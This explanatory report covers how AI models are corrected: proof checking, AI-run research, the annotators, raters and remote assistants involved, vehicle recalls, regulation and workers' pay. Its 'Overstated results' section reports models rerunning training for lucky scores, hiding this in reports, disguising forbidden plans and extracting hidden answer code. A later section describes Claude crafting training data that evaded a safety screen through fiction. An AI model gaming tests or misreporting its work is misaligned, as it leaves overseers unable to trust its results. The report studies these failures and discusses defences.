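Costs could fall furthest where AI can prove that a program is correct. In formal verification, someone states a property exactly and proves mathematically that the program always has it. This used to take a great deal of work. The proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years and ran to 200,000 lines, for a program of 8,700 lines, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025).

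In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). Reading them at one line a second would take a person 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work.

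Nobody has to read the proofs a model writes, because a small program called a proof checker tests every step. As Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction*, it doesn't matter if the model writes nonsense, since the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model tries again. The checker is short enough for people to verify separately, so the effort of checking proofs depends very little on how trustworthy the model is.

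A proof can also cover cases that no amount of testing could reach. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the scope of the result. For 239 small test programs built from the libraries, Claude proved roughly this statement:

for every input smaller than 64 MB, the program ends normally, without a crash or memory error.

There are more than 2^500,000,000 such inputs. By the rule of three, passing a million tests would show only that fewer than about three in a million inputs drawn the same way cause a failure. The proof rules out failure on every input, within a mathematical model of one type of chip and the Linux operating system.

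The comparison with seL4 exaggerates the saving, because the seL4 proof showed that the program does everything its specification requires, while a library can meet Claude's standard and still return the wrong answer, as long as it doesn't crash. But 123 libraries is far more than specialists could have covered in the same way, so the cost has fallen, though nobody can give an exact ratio.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck in formal verification has moved from writing proofs to choosing the right specifications, models and assumptions. They work for a company that sells verification, but independent programmers make similar points. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is very optimistic about the method but still warns that verified systems can have bugs.

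Most model behaviour has no exact specification. To prove that a chatbot never flatters users, someone would have to define flattery for every possible conversation, including those where praise is deserved. A definition simple enough for a proof, such as never using the word "brilliant", would miss most flattery. Proofs are better suited to the software around an agent. Engineers can state exactly that a program must never let an agent open a certain folder or spend more than $100, and they might be able to prove that the program obeys this rule. Such a proof would limit the damage from a fault in the model, but the fault would remain.

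### Overstated results

AI is weaker at research without a definite right answer, which improving a model often requires. In a test described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a better post-training method, giving each 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. The researchers compared the results with a recent method developed by humans, unknown to the models, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain after the researchers allowed for slower training and excluded improvements due to luck. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

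Both models overstated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores, although they had noted in their reasoning that this would inflate the results. Fable 5 wrote that the reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its final report, and Sol left them out of its report. If chance moves a method's score up or down by about one point, the best of 20 identical runs will be almost two points too high on average. The researchers had to check every result themselves, which used up some of the time the AI was meant to save.

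Chen and colleagues found the same trick in their own agents. Their monitor and a follow-up review confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and 26 of those were reruns in the hope of a lucky score. Others disguised a forbidden plan or copied a benchmark's format into the training data. None of these attempts became a winning method, but the researchers note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

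Cheating can make a test result almost meaningless. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates advanced AI, tried to measure how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. The answer depended heavily on how METR detected and counted cheating. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

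Newer models' work still needs review. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for employees on any of its tasks. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% of that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. In research tasks, the models tended to rely on their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, a serious weakness in a model that has to judge whether a correction succeeded.

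Epoch AI's tasks include graphic design and data-centre research, so the scores do not directly measure skill at correcting models. But the pattern fits the other evidence. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, write that leading models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, and fell short at designing informative experiments or interpreting the results. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* likewise contrasts agents' progress on easily verified tasks with real research, which is much more open-ended.

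### Harmful data that passes a screen

If AI writes the corrective data, someone has to make sure the data is safe. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tested whether a safety screen could guarantee this. They told Claude to write training data that would make a small research model misaligned, and let it practise against the screen. Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded, mostly through fiction and role-play.

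Claude was following instructions, so the experiment is evidence about the screen and not about what Claude would do unprompted. Repeated attempts are a problem for any screen. If one stops 99% of harmful datasets and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 300 gets through is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

An agent that learns from each rejection should need fewer attempts. Developers can reduce the risk by limiting the number of attempts, by keeping a second screen whose results never reach the agent, and by testing the trained model as well as the data.

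### The work that remains for people

AI saves people the most work in reading ordinary outputs, writing attack prompts and corrective examples, rerunning old tests, and sorting a monitor's first alerts. Epoch AI dropped a simple chart-making task from its study because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work.

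People still set the standard that AI agents work towards. In Chen and colleagues' study, the researchers chose the ten faults, and before accepting a benchmark they read about 25 of its examples and 25 model responses. The agents could then improve the scores cheaply, but they could not check whether a benchmark measured the right thing. For a new fault without a benchmark, they would have had no score to improve.

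Disputed cases also need people, because sensible reviewers can disagree about whether an agent needed permission or whether praise was deserved. Running more automatic searches turns up more of these cases, so the total work could grow even as the time spent on each one falls.

Testing an AI checker involves seeing whether it catches known faults, comparing its verdicts with those of independent reviewers and looking for cheating in the results. AI can do part of this, but a chain of AI checkers has to end in something that people have good reason to trust. For a proof, this is a small checking program, and for most model behaviour it is a sample of cases that people have judged carefully.

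People still make the decision to release a model, but for a different reason. Tests could show OpenAI that GPT-6.1 Astra was more persistent than its predecessor and less honest about its actions, but a person had to decide how much dishonesty to accept in exchange for the extra persistence, and answer for the consequences.

These remaining tasks limit the total saving. If people must still do a share h of the original work, and AI makes the rest s times faster, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

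1 / (h + (1 − h)/s).

If human work takes up a fifth of the original correction time (h = 0.2) and AI does the rest ten times faster (s = 10), correction becomes about 3.6 times faster overall. Even if AI did its share instantly, correction would be at most five times faster unless people also did their own part faster.

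## Who does the work, and how is it organised?

Most of the people who help correct a language model don't work for the company that developed it. They include users, contractors, outside testers and the staff of businesses that build the model into their own products.

| Group | Task | Employer | Where they work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Report failures and rate replies | None | Wherever the product is available |
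| Annotators and raters | Label examples, write ideal answers, score outputs | Mostly contracting firms | Many countries, including Kenya, India and the US |
| Hired specialists | Write and grade hard tasks from their own profession | Usually self-employed, hired through an agency | Mostly at home |
| Red-teamers | Try to make the model fail | The developer, a contractor or a government institute | Spread across many countries |
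| Behaviour staff | Decide how the model should behave and investigate complaints | The developer | Mainly its own offices |
| Engineers on call | Change prompts and filters, roll back updates | The developer | Mainly its own offices |
| Outside auditors | Test the model or check the company's procedures | Non-profits, public bodies, certification firms | Mainly the US and Europe |
| Customers' staff | Correct wrong outputs, adjust instructions, retest after updates | The business that uses the model | Their own workplaces |

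A fault usually passes through several of these groups. A user complains, and support staff or an automatic scan picks out the complaint. Behaviour staff try to reproduce the failure and decide whether it points to a fault. If it does, engineers apply a quick fix. If the model needs more training, annotators or specialists write and score new examples, sometimes without knowing which fault the examples are for. Red-teamers and auditors test the new version, and customers find out whether it broke anything in their products.

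Each handover can lose information. Suppose users report one failure in 100, support staff pass on one report in ten, and investigators can reproduce half of those. The product then fails 100 × 10 × 2 = 2,000 times, on average, for every failure engineers can study. By Bishop and Bloomfield's reasoning, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 2,000 times what it would be if engineers could study every failure. Doubling the share of failures users report would lower that limit as much as doubling the exposure.

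When a customer corrects a fault, the fix often stays with that customer. When reviewers at the Canadian bank BMO flag a wrong mortgage decision, the bank's system rewrites the skills of the bank's own agent. The model's developer may not hear about the fault, so other businesses may have to discover it again.

Auditors can find a fault but usually can't repair it. *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning*, a training text on AI systems that process personal data, gives the example of an audit that finds a face-recognition model missing darker-skinned people more often. The developer then has to collect more varied data and retrain the model. The text recommends repeating audits after deployment, since updates and changing data can introduce new biases.

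The groups differ greatly in size. OpenAI's Model Behavior team, which shaped the personality of its models, had about 14 members when the company merged it into a larger training team in September 2025, according to TechCrunch. OpenAI used more than 100 outside red-teamers from 29 countries to test the original GPT-4o. The largest contracting firms have tens of thousands of people signed up.

### From general raters to specialists

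Developers used to hire annotators mainly for tasks that most people could do after reading some instructions. In late 2021 OpenAI hired Sama, an American firm with offices in Nairobi, to label passages describing violence, hate speech and sexual abuse. TIME reported in 2023 that about three dozen workers did the labelling. OpenAI used their labels to train a filter for ChatGPT.

Google relies partly on GlobalLogic, a contractor owned by the Japanese company Hitachi, to check the answers of its Gemini models. According to the Guardian, GlobalLogic started in 2023 with 25 "super raters", a grade above its general raters, and had almost 2,000 by September 2025, most of them in the US. Some worked in groups with specialist knowledge. Wired reported that same month that more than 200 of the contract workers had lost their jobs.

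Also in September 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI dismissed about 500 general annotators, roughly a third of its annotation team, and said it would expand its team of specialists tenfold. One likely reason is that models have improved. Once a model rarely makes mistakes that an ordinary reader would notice, its developer needs specialists such as doctors or programmers to find the rest. Wen and colleagues found that judges who lack the time or knowledge to check an answer can make matters worse.

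Mercor, which started as a recruitment company in 2023, now supplies such specialists. By October 2025 it had more than 30,000 contractors, including doctors, lawyers and bankers, and investors valued it at $10 billion. Much of their work is writing difficult tasks with rubrics, which list what a good answer must contain. A grading model can then apply each rubric to many answers. If a doctor spends two hours on a rubric and the grading model uses it 10,000 times, each answer takes less than a second of the doctor's time, but a mistake in the rubric affects all 10,000 scores.

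Surge AI, which recruits contractors through a website called DataAnnotation, had revenue of more than $1 billion in 2024. Scale AI, long the best-known company in the business, had about $870 million. Scale's position weakened when Meta bought 49% of it in June 2025 for about $14 billion. Google and OpenAI, which compete with Meta, moved to reduce their work with Scale, and in July Scale laid off about 200 employees and stopped working with 500 contractors. A developer that switches suppliers may lose raters who have spent months learning to apply its rules to difficult cases.

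### Waymo's remote assistants

Contractors seldom publish how their work fits into a particular correction. The layers are easier to see at Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, because its cars fail on public streets and US law requires it to report safety defects. Waymo makes a driving system rather than a chatbot, but its software also has to predict what people will do.

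When a car encounters an ambiguous situation, its software can send a question to a remote assistant, a person in an operations centre. The assistant might check whether the car is empty or suggest a path around an obstacle. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 assistants were on duty at any given time in February 2026. They served a fleet of 3,000 cars that gave more than 400,000 rides and drove over four million miles a week.

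Keeping 70 people on duty day and night takes 70 × 168 = 11,760 hours of work a week, or about 294 people working 40 hours each. The cars drove roughly 340 miles for each hour of this work.

McNamara (2026), Waymo's head of operations, wrote in a letter to US Senator Edward Markey that about half of the assistants worked in two cities in the Philippines, where Waymo supervised them through vendor companies. The others worked in Arizona and Michigan. Only the Event Response Team, a US team of the most experienced assistants, could handle the most complex tasks, such as responding to collisions, talking to police and arranging a tow.

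Waymo's assistants answer individual requests from the cars, but they don't steer them or watch them continuously. The car's software can reject their advice, and it resolves most requests before an assistant replies. Waymo has built one tool that comes closer to remote driving, which lets a US assistant move a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph. At the time of the letter, Waymo had used it only in training.

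Other companies set different limits on what their assistants can do. Tesla told Markey that its assistants, all in the US, can take direct control of a car at up to 10 mph as a last resort. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, allows its assistants only to give advice, and it reviews recordings of the sessions to improve its product, according to Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*. An assistant's answer can therefore both get a vehicle past an obstacle and give engineers an example of something the software could not handle alone.

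### Senator Markey's criticism

Senator Edward J. Markey put the same questions to seven companies and published his findings in *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by his office. None of the companies would disclose how often people helped their vehicles. Only Waymo had assistants overseas, and only Waymo had a substantial share of assistants without a US driving licence. The report also criticised the delay in sending information between car and assistant. At Waymo, the delay was typically 250 milliseconds each way for overseas centres and 150 for American ones.

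Waymo had already defended itself on most of these points in its letter. Its Philippine assistants hold local licences and train on the road rules of the places they serve. It argued that the delay matters little because the car keeps driving itself while it waits for advice. It withheld the rate of requests as a trade secret, but said requests per mile had fallen materially as the software improved.

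Waymo's answer on delay is fairly convincing. The research Markey's office cites, which found that a 300-millisecond delay can be dangerous, was about remote driving. An extra tenth of a second is unlikely to matter when someone is answering a yes-or-no question from a stopped car.

Markey has a better case on disclosure, because outsiders can't tell from Waymo's staffing figures how much the service depends on human help. If each of the 70 assistants on duty answered one request a minute, together they could answer about 700,000 a week, or nearly two for every ride. At one request every ten minutes, they would answer about one for every six rides. In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's programme and confirmed that the assistants give advice and do not drive, but that doesn't show how often the cars need them.

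The cars can also act on wrong answers from an assistant. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, describes a case in Austin, Texas. On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car with nobody inside stopped for a school bus that was loading children. It asked an assistant, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

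Markey's office cited the case as a reason to doubt the companies' claim that their software would ignore dangerous advice. The case is much weaker evidence against using overseas staff, because this assistant was in Michigan. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause.

### The school-bus fault

The January incident came two months after Waymo had installed a fix for cars that drove past school buses. The original fault was a regression, introduced by a release dated 20 August 2025 that changed how the software predicted the behaviour of other road users. The software already had a feature that moved a car out of the way if it was blocking a bus. After the release, it sometimes wrongly judged that a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus was blocking the bus, and made the car drive on. The table shows how the fault passed through the organisation. It draws mainly on Waymo's account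 in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the US.

| Date in 2025 | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 22 September | Waymo's field monitoring | Recorded the first event that engineers later traced to the fault |
| September | A television station in Atlanta | Broadcast a video of a Waymo car driving around a school bus |
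| 17 October | NHTSA | Opened an investigation |
| October | Waymo's engineers | Noticed that such events were increasing, found the cause and wrote a fix |
| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee | Decided to release the fix outside the normal schedule |
| 5–17 November | Waymo | Installed it on all 3,067 affected vehicles in stages |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board | Decided to conduct a formal recall |

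People outside Waymo helped to get scattered failures recognised as a fault. WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* describes how a video from Atlanta prompted NHTSA's investigation. The Austin school district documented 19 violations and asked Waymo to stop operating while its buses were picking up and dropping off children. Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, then asked Waymo whether it had stopped operating at those times, whether it had a software fix and whether it planned a recall. Because Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, NHTSA thought it very likely that similar incidents had happened before the one in the video.

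Waymo's update may not have fixed the problem. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles because most of the known school bus incidents had happened after Waymo said the update was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

The update clearly did not end the failures, but it may have lowered the rate of violations, even though most of them came later. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months, while the period after the fix lasted almost a year, and the fleet's weekly mileage had at least doubled by February. Some of the later incidents may also have had other causes. In the January case, the car stopped and asked for help, and a human gave the wrong answer.

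### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo has had more trouble with freeway construction zones, where it has tried three rounds of correction in one year. In April 2026 six of its cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it tracked and responded to closures. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where people were working. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes these incidents to software that sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

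Waymo took its cars off freeways again, recalled 3,871 vehicles, and began returning to freeways on 25 June. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo also arranged for remote assistants to do more if a car entered one anyway, so part of the correction was extra human work.

The failures returned in the autumn. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that recall documents list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, says three cars entered a closure on Route 101 on 5 November, so accounts of the sequence differ. Another car tried to pass police who were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

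On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, concluding that they posed an "imminent hazard to public safety" despite earlier corrective actions and restrictions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in all five areas that had them, including three outside California. It continued to serve city streets and to test on freeways with trained staff at the wheel. To return to California's freeways, Waymo must show that its driverless cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

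Waymo's reports list 13 events in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and the later documents list 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. The fleet grew by about 16% between the two recalls, but Waymo has not published its freeway mileage for either period, so nobody outside the company can calculate the number of events per freeway mile. The figures also leave out the summer, when the cars may have done better, but they are still poor evidence of a lasting fix.

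On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. The one for closed lanes had no permanent remedy yet, so Waymo kept the cars off freeways as a temporary measure. The other concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's signal and something then blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had finished an update to address this problem on 6 November, before filing the recall, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). It is too early to know whether the fix will last.

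A restriction can also take the place of a repair for vehicles on ordinary roads. In May 2026 Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because they could slow down and then drive into standing water. It had only an interim remedy at the time, and NHTSA (2026) required it to file an amended report describing the final one.

Waymo calculates that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers, and it reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents. A system can have a very good average record and still repeat a rare mistake, especially one that seldom causes a crash.

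### Legal duties to keep correcting

Under US law, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect in its vehicles must report it to NHTSA within five working days and repair it free of charge. Waymo's Safety Board decided on the construction-zone recall on Monday 8 June 2026, and the company's report is dated that Friday. Such a recall can be a software update, with no need to bring cars to a garage. Waymo owns the whole fleet, so it had no other owners to find or notify. The manufacturer's duty continues if the repair proves inadequate, and NHTSA checks whether repairs are adequate through recall queries like the one on school buses.

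A US manufacturer of medical software normally needs new clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a significant change to a device, which would delay updates to a model that needs regular retraining. Since December 2022 the law has allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and what risks they could bring. Once the plan is approved, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time.

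Suppose a plan covers software that looks for strokes in brain scans. It allows retraining on new scans if the updated version still finds at least 95% of strokes in a fixed test set and raises false alarms on no more than 10% of healthy scans. The manufacturer could not use the plan to release a version that finds 97% of strokes but raises false alarms on 12% of healthy scans. It also could not use the plan to start diagnosing tumours, because changes generally have to stay within the device's intended use. The plan makes routine correction faster, but an unexpected fault may need a change that the plan does not cover.

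The EU's AI Act imposes the broadest duties. Providers of high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, must collect and analyse data on each system's performance for as long as it is in use. A provider that has reason to think its system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. It must report a serious incident, such as serious harm to someone's health, within 15 days of learning about it. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for a widespread violation or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. As with the FDA's plans, changes that the provider specified and assessed in advance don't require a new assessment.

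These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the European Parliament and the Council both backed new dates of 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products that other EU safety laws cover, such as lifts and toys.

Separate rules for general-purpose models, including those behind chatbots, have applied since 2 August 2025, although developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring older models into line. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce serious risks, track serious incidents, and report them without undue delay, along with possible corrective measures. The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026.

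The law therefore covers only some model faults. A developer would have to report an incident in which its model seriously harmed someone's health, but the Act does not require it to remove every trace of flattery or every unnecessary mention of goblins. Companies correct most faults like these because users complain or staff think the product should be better.

Data-protection law can create a further duty, because someone whose address a model has memorised can ask the developer to erase it. *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning* notes that European regulators expect developers to consider techniques for removing or suppressing personal data in trained models, even though this is technically difficult.

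### Models with public weights

All these duties are easier to meet when the company controls every copy of its system. OpenAI runs ChatGPT on servers it controls, so it could return every user to an older version of GPT-4o in about a day. Waymo can send new software to its whole fleet. But some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, and once other people have copies, the developer can't change or delete them.

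The developer can still publish a corrected version, remove the old one from its own website and warn people about the fault. Each operator then decides whether to switch. If a model runs on 100,000 systems and operators update 70% of them within a year, the fault remains on 30,000. Some of the remaining operators will not have heard about the fault, and others may have built products that depend on the old version. People who want to misuse the model have good reason to keep the old version.

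People who download a model's weights can also undo corrections the developer made before release. In 2023 Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish used further training to remove most of the safety training from several sizes of Meta's Llama 2, using a single GPU and less than $200 per model. Filters offer little protection, because whoever runs the model can switch them off. A developer therefore has to deal with the most dangerous abilities before publishing the weights, for example by leaving certain material out of the training data.

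Public weights also help with correction. Researchers can examine the model directly, and much of the work on editing, steering and estimating rare failures depends on that access. A business can repair a fault without waiting for the developer, or keep a version that works well and avoid regressions from updates it did not ask for. But it must then do its own monitoring, patching and retesting, and thousands of businesses may each repeat work that a company hosting its model would do once.

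Modified copies of a model make responsibility harder to assign. People often retrain a public model for their own purposes and publish the result, and a patch for the original may not work on these copies. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, someone who modifies a general-purpose model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Ordinary retraining uses far less, so most people who modify a leading model don't have those duties.

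The Commission can order a developer to withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. If the model's weights are public, such an order could end official downloads and require a warning, but it could not retrieve copies already on other people's computers.

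## How is the work paid and valued?

Pay for correcting AI models ranges from less than $2 to several hundred dollars an hour. It depends heavily on a worker's country, employer and qualifications, and only loosely on how much harm the corrections prevent.

### Pay from Nairobi to San Francisco

No single survey covers all these workers, so the table combines reports from different years. TIME published the figures for Sama and for Karya, an Indian non-profit, in 2023. Also in 2023, the Washington Post interviewed freelancers in the Philippines who worked through Remotasks, a platform owned by Scale AI. The Guardian reported the rates for Google's raters in 2025, and the Wall Street Journal reported OpenAI's share awards. The platform rates come from a count on 5 December 2026 by the job board AITraining.jobs, in *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*.

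| Workers | Pay | Period | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sama staff labelling text for OpenAI, Kenya | $1.32–$2 an hour after tax | 2021–22 | Jobs depended on a few large clients |
| Remotasks freelancers, Philippines | Often below the local minimum wage of $6–$10 a day | 2023 | No guaranteed work; payments often late or reduced |
| Karya workers, India | At least $5 an hour | 2023 | Karya capped each person's total at about $1,500 |
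| Raters for Google's Gemini, mostly in the US | From $16 an hour, or $21 for "super raters" | 2025 | Jobs with contracting firms; more than 200 people lost theirs |
| People hired through AI training platforms | Median advertised rate of $50 an hour, typically $35–$150 | December 2026 | Mostly project work |
| OpenAI employees | About $1.5 million a year each in shares, on average | 2025 | Ordinary employment |

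The OpenAI average covers all employees, most of whom don't correct models, and a few very large awards raise it. The platform median mixes specialists with ordinary annotators. Rates also vary a lot for similar work. Surge AI advertised $300 an hour and Volga Partners $24 for law, medicine and finance jobs open to US residents, according to AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*. Only 18% of all the jobs on the board were open to applicants worldwide, so most annotators in Nairobi or Manila could not apply for most of them.

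Workers receive only part of what the developer spends. TIME reported that OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour for labelling, roughly six to nine times what the labellers took home. Sama replied that the fee also had to cover its buildings, managers and staff benefits.

### Advertised rates and actual earnings

An hourly rate is a poor guide to income when people spend much of their time looking for tasks, taking unpaid tests or waiting for a project to start. Actual earnings per hour are

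advertised rate × paid hours / (paid hours + unpaid hours).

Someone who is paid for 20 hours a week at $50 an hour and spends another 10 unpaid hours searching and qualifying for work earns about $33 an hour. If the platform also rejects a tenth of the work without paying for it, the rate falls to $30.

The best measurements come from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an older platform where people do small online tasks, including labelling data. Hara and colleagues analysed records of 3.8 million tasks done by 2,676 workers and found that the median worker earned about $2 an hour (*A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk*, 2018). The average customer paid more than $11 an hour, but the customers who paid least posted the most work. Toxtli, Suri and Savage tracked 100 workers for a week and found that they spent about a third of their time on unpaid activities such as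 searching for tasks (*Quantifying the Invisible Labor in Crowd Work*, 2021).

Of 36 freelancers the Washington Post interviewed, 34 said that Remotasks had delayed, reduced or cancelled payments. One said she spent four hours on a task meant to earn her $2 and was paid 30 cents, which is 7.5 cents an hour instead of 50. Scale AI, which owns Remotasks, replied that delays and interruptions were very rare. The newspaper didn't choose its interviewees at random, so the true share with such problems could be much lower.

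Specialists lose more money when a project ends early. A lawyer who works 15 hours a week at $100 an hour earns $78,000 if the project lasts a year and $12,000 if the developer cancels it after eight weeks. In November 2025, according to news reports, Mercor ended a project for Meta on which more than 5,000 contractors had earned $21 an hour, and offered many of them similar work at $16. Contractors in California have sued Scale AI and Surge AI, arguing that they were employees and that the companies owed them for unpaid time.

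### Harm from disturbing material

Someone usually has to read and label descriptions of child abuse to teach a filter to recognise them. Workers at Sama, which had a contract with OpenAI, told TIME they had to get through 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama put the number at 70. One man said he had recurring visions after reading a description of sexual abuse. Sama said it offered individual and group counselling, but the workers said the sessions were rare and did not help. Sama ended the contract in February 2022, eight months early.

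In *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, Koebler (2026) interviewed Michael Geoffrey Asia, who spent eight hours a day in Kenya annotating pornography for an AI company. In a second job, he wrote messages to lonely people while posing as different characters behind AI sex chatbots. Asia described insomnia, post-traumatic stress disorder and damage to his marriage.

The strongest clinical evidence concerns content moderators, who remove posts from social networks. They don't usually correct AI models, but they see similar material to the people who do, and Sama employed both groups in Nairobi. In December 2024, lawyers for former Facebook moderators filed medical reports by Ian Kanyanya, head of mental health services at Kenya's largest public hospital. Kanyanya had diagnosed PTSD in more than 140 of the moderators and classed 81% of the cases as severe or extremely severe. The moderators were suing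 for compensation and had volunteered for assessment, so the reports can't show how common PTSD is among all moderators, but they are good evidence that many people became seriously ill. In 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a similar case in the US, without admitting wrongdoing.

It is hard to tell how much of this exposure continues. Automatic filters can now handle much of the obvious material, so people have to see fewer items. But the items that filters pass to people are often the unclear ones, which may need a closer look.

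### The end of Sama

Sama's history shows how little protection these workers have when a large client leaves. Tech-ish, a Kenyan technology site, reports that the company began labelling data for Meta in 2017 and by 2019 was also moderating Meta's content for all of Africa. Sama stopped moderating content in 2023, after lawsuits and complaints about conditions, and concentrated on data annotation.

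In February 2026, some of Sama's annotators told journalists that they had to watch private footage recorded by people wearing Meta's smart glasses, including scenes of sex. Meta ended its contract with Sama less than two months later, according to Ars Technica's *Meta cuts contractors who reported seeing Ray-Ban Meta users have sex* (2026). The timing is consistent with retaliation but doesn't prove it. Sama issued redundancy notices to 1,108 people (TechCabal, *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends*) and promised them counselling. It also said it paid living wages. The workers had six days' notice (Booth, 2026, *Kenyan firm sacks more than 1,000 workers after losing Meta contract*).

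By November Sama was closing down and selling its assets. In a letter to creditors seen by Perrigo (2026, *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*), the company blamed lawsuits.

Courts still have to decide whether Meta owes Sama's former workers anything. In a case brought by 184 former moderators, Meta argued that they could not sue it in Kenya because it was not based there. The Court of Appeal ruled against Meta on that point in September 2024, according to BHRRC, an organisation that tracks companies' effects on human rights. The labour court has repeatedly postponed its next ruling, most recently in February 2026. Muthoni reports in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* that 30 former moderators are claiming 3.6 billion Kenyan shillings in a separate case. That is 120 million shillings each, or a little over $900,000.

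If Sama's assets don't cover its debts, an award against Sama alone may be worth little. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (Ngugi, 2026) describes a campaign by The Oversight Lab, an African human rights group, for compensation, investigations and tighter rules for outsourcing firms. The group argues that under the present system, workers can pursue a contractor but not the company that benefited from their work.

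Workers have also organised. More than 150 moderators voted to form a union in Nairobi in 2023. Asia is now secretary general of Kenya's Data Labelers Association, which wants better pay, mental health care and benefits, and an end to strict secrecy agreements. In the US, some of Google's raters joined the Alphabet Workers Union, and two filed complaints alleging that GlobalLogic had dismissed them unfairly. Google replied that the raters worked for GlobalLogic or its subcontractors, and that those firms were responsible for their conditions.

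### Why correction gets little credit

Successful correction is hard to see. If a tester stops an update that would make a model flatter its users, nobody can identify the people it would have harmed. In *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, Repenning and Sterman (2001) studied improvement programmes in manufacturing and product development and found that managers tended to reward people who rescued troubled projects. Staff who prevented the trouble seemed to have contributed less, so companies spent too little time on prevention and had more crises.

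New models also attract more credit than the data behind them. Sambasivan and colleagues (2021) interviewed 53 people building AI for uses such as cancer detection, lending and wildlife protection in India, the US, and East and West Africa. The title of their study, *"Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work"*, comes from one of the interviews. Ninety-two per cent of those interviewed had experienced at least one "data cascade", in which an early problem with data causes damage later. In a typical case, a team trains a model on clean images and finds after launch that dust or a badly placed camera ruins its results. The team may then have to collect the data again.

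About a third of the people interviewed had seen cascades caused by conflicting rewards. For example, a project might ask health workers to record data on top of their normal duties without paying them extra or explaining why. Developers also had reason to neglect data, because publications and promotions depended mostly on models. The study is good evidence of how such problems arise. But it relied on people's memories and did not compare projects that valued data work with projects that didn't, so it can't show how many failures better rewards would prevent.

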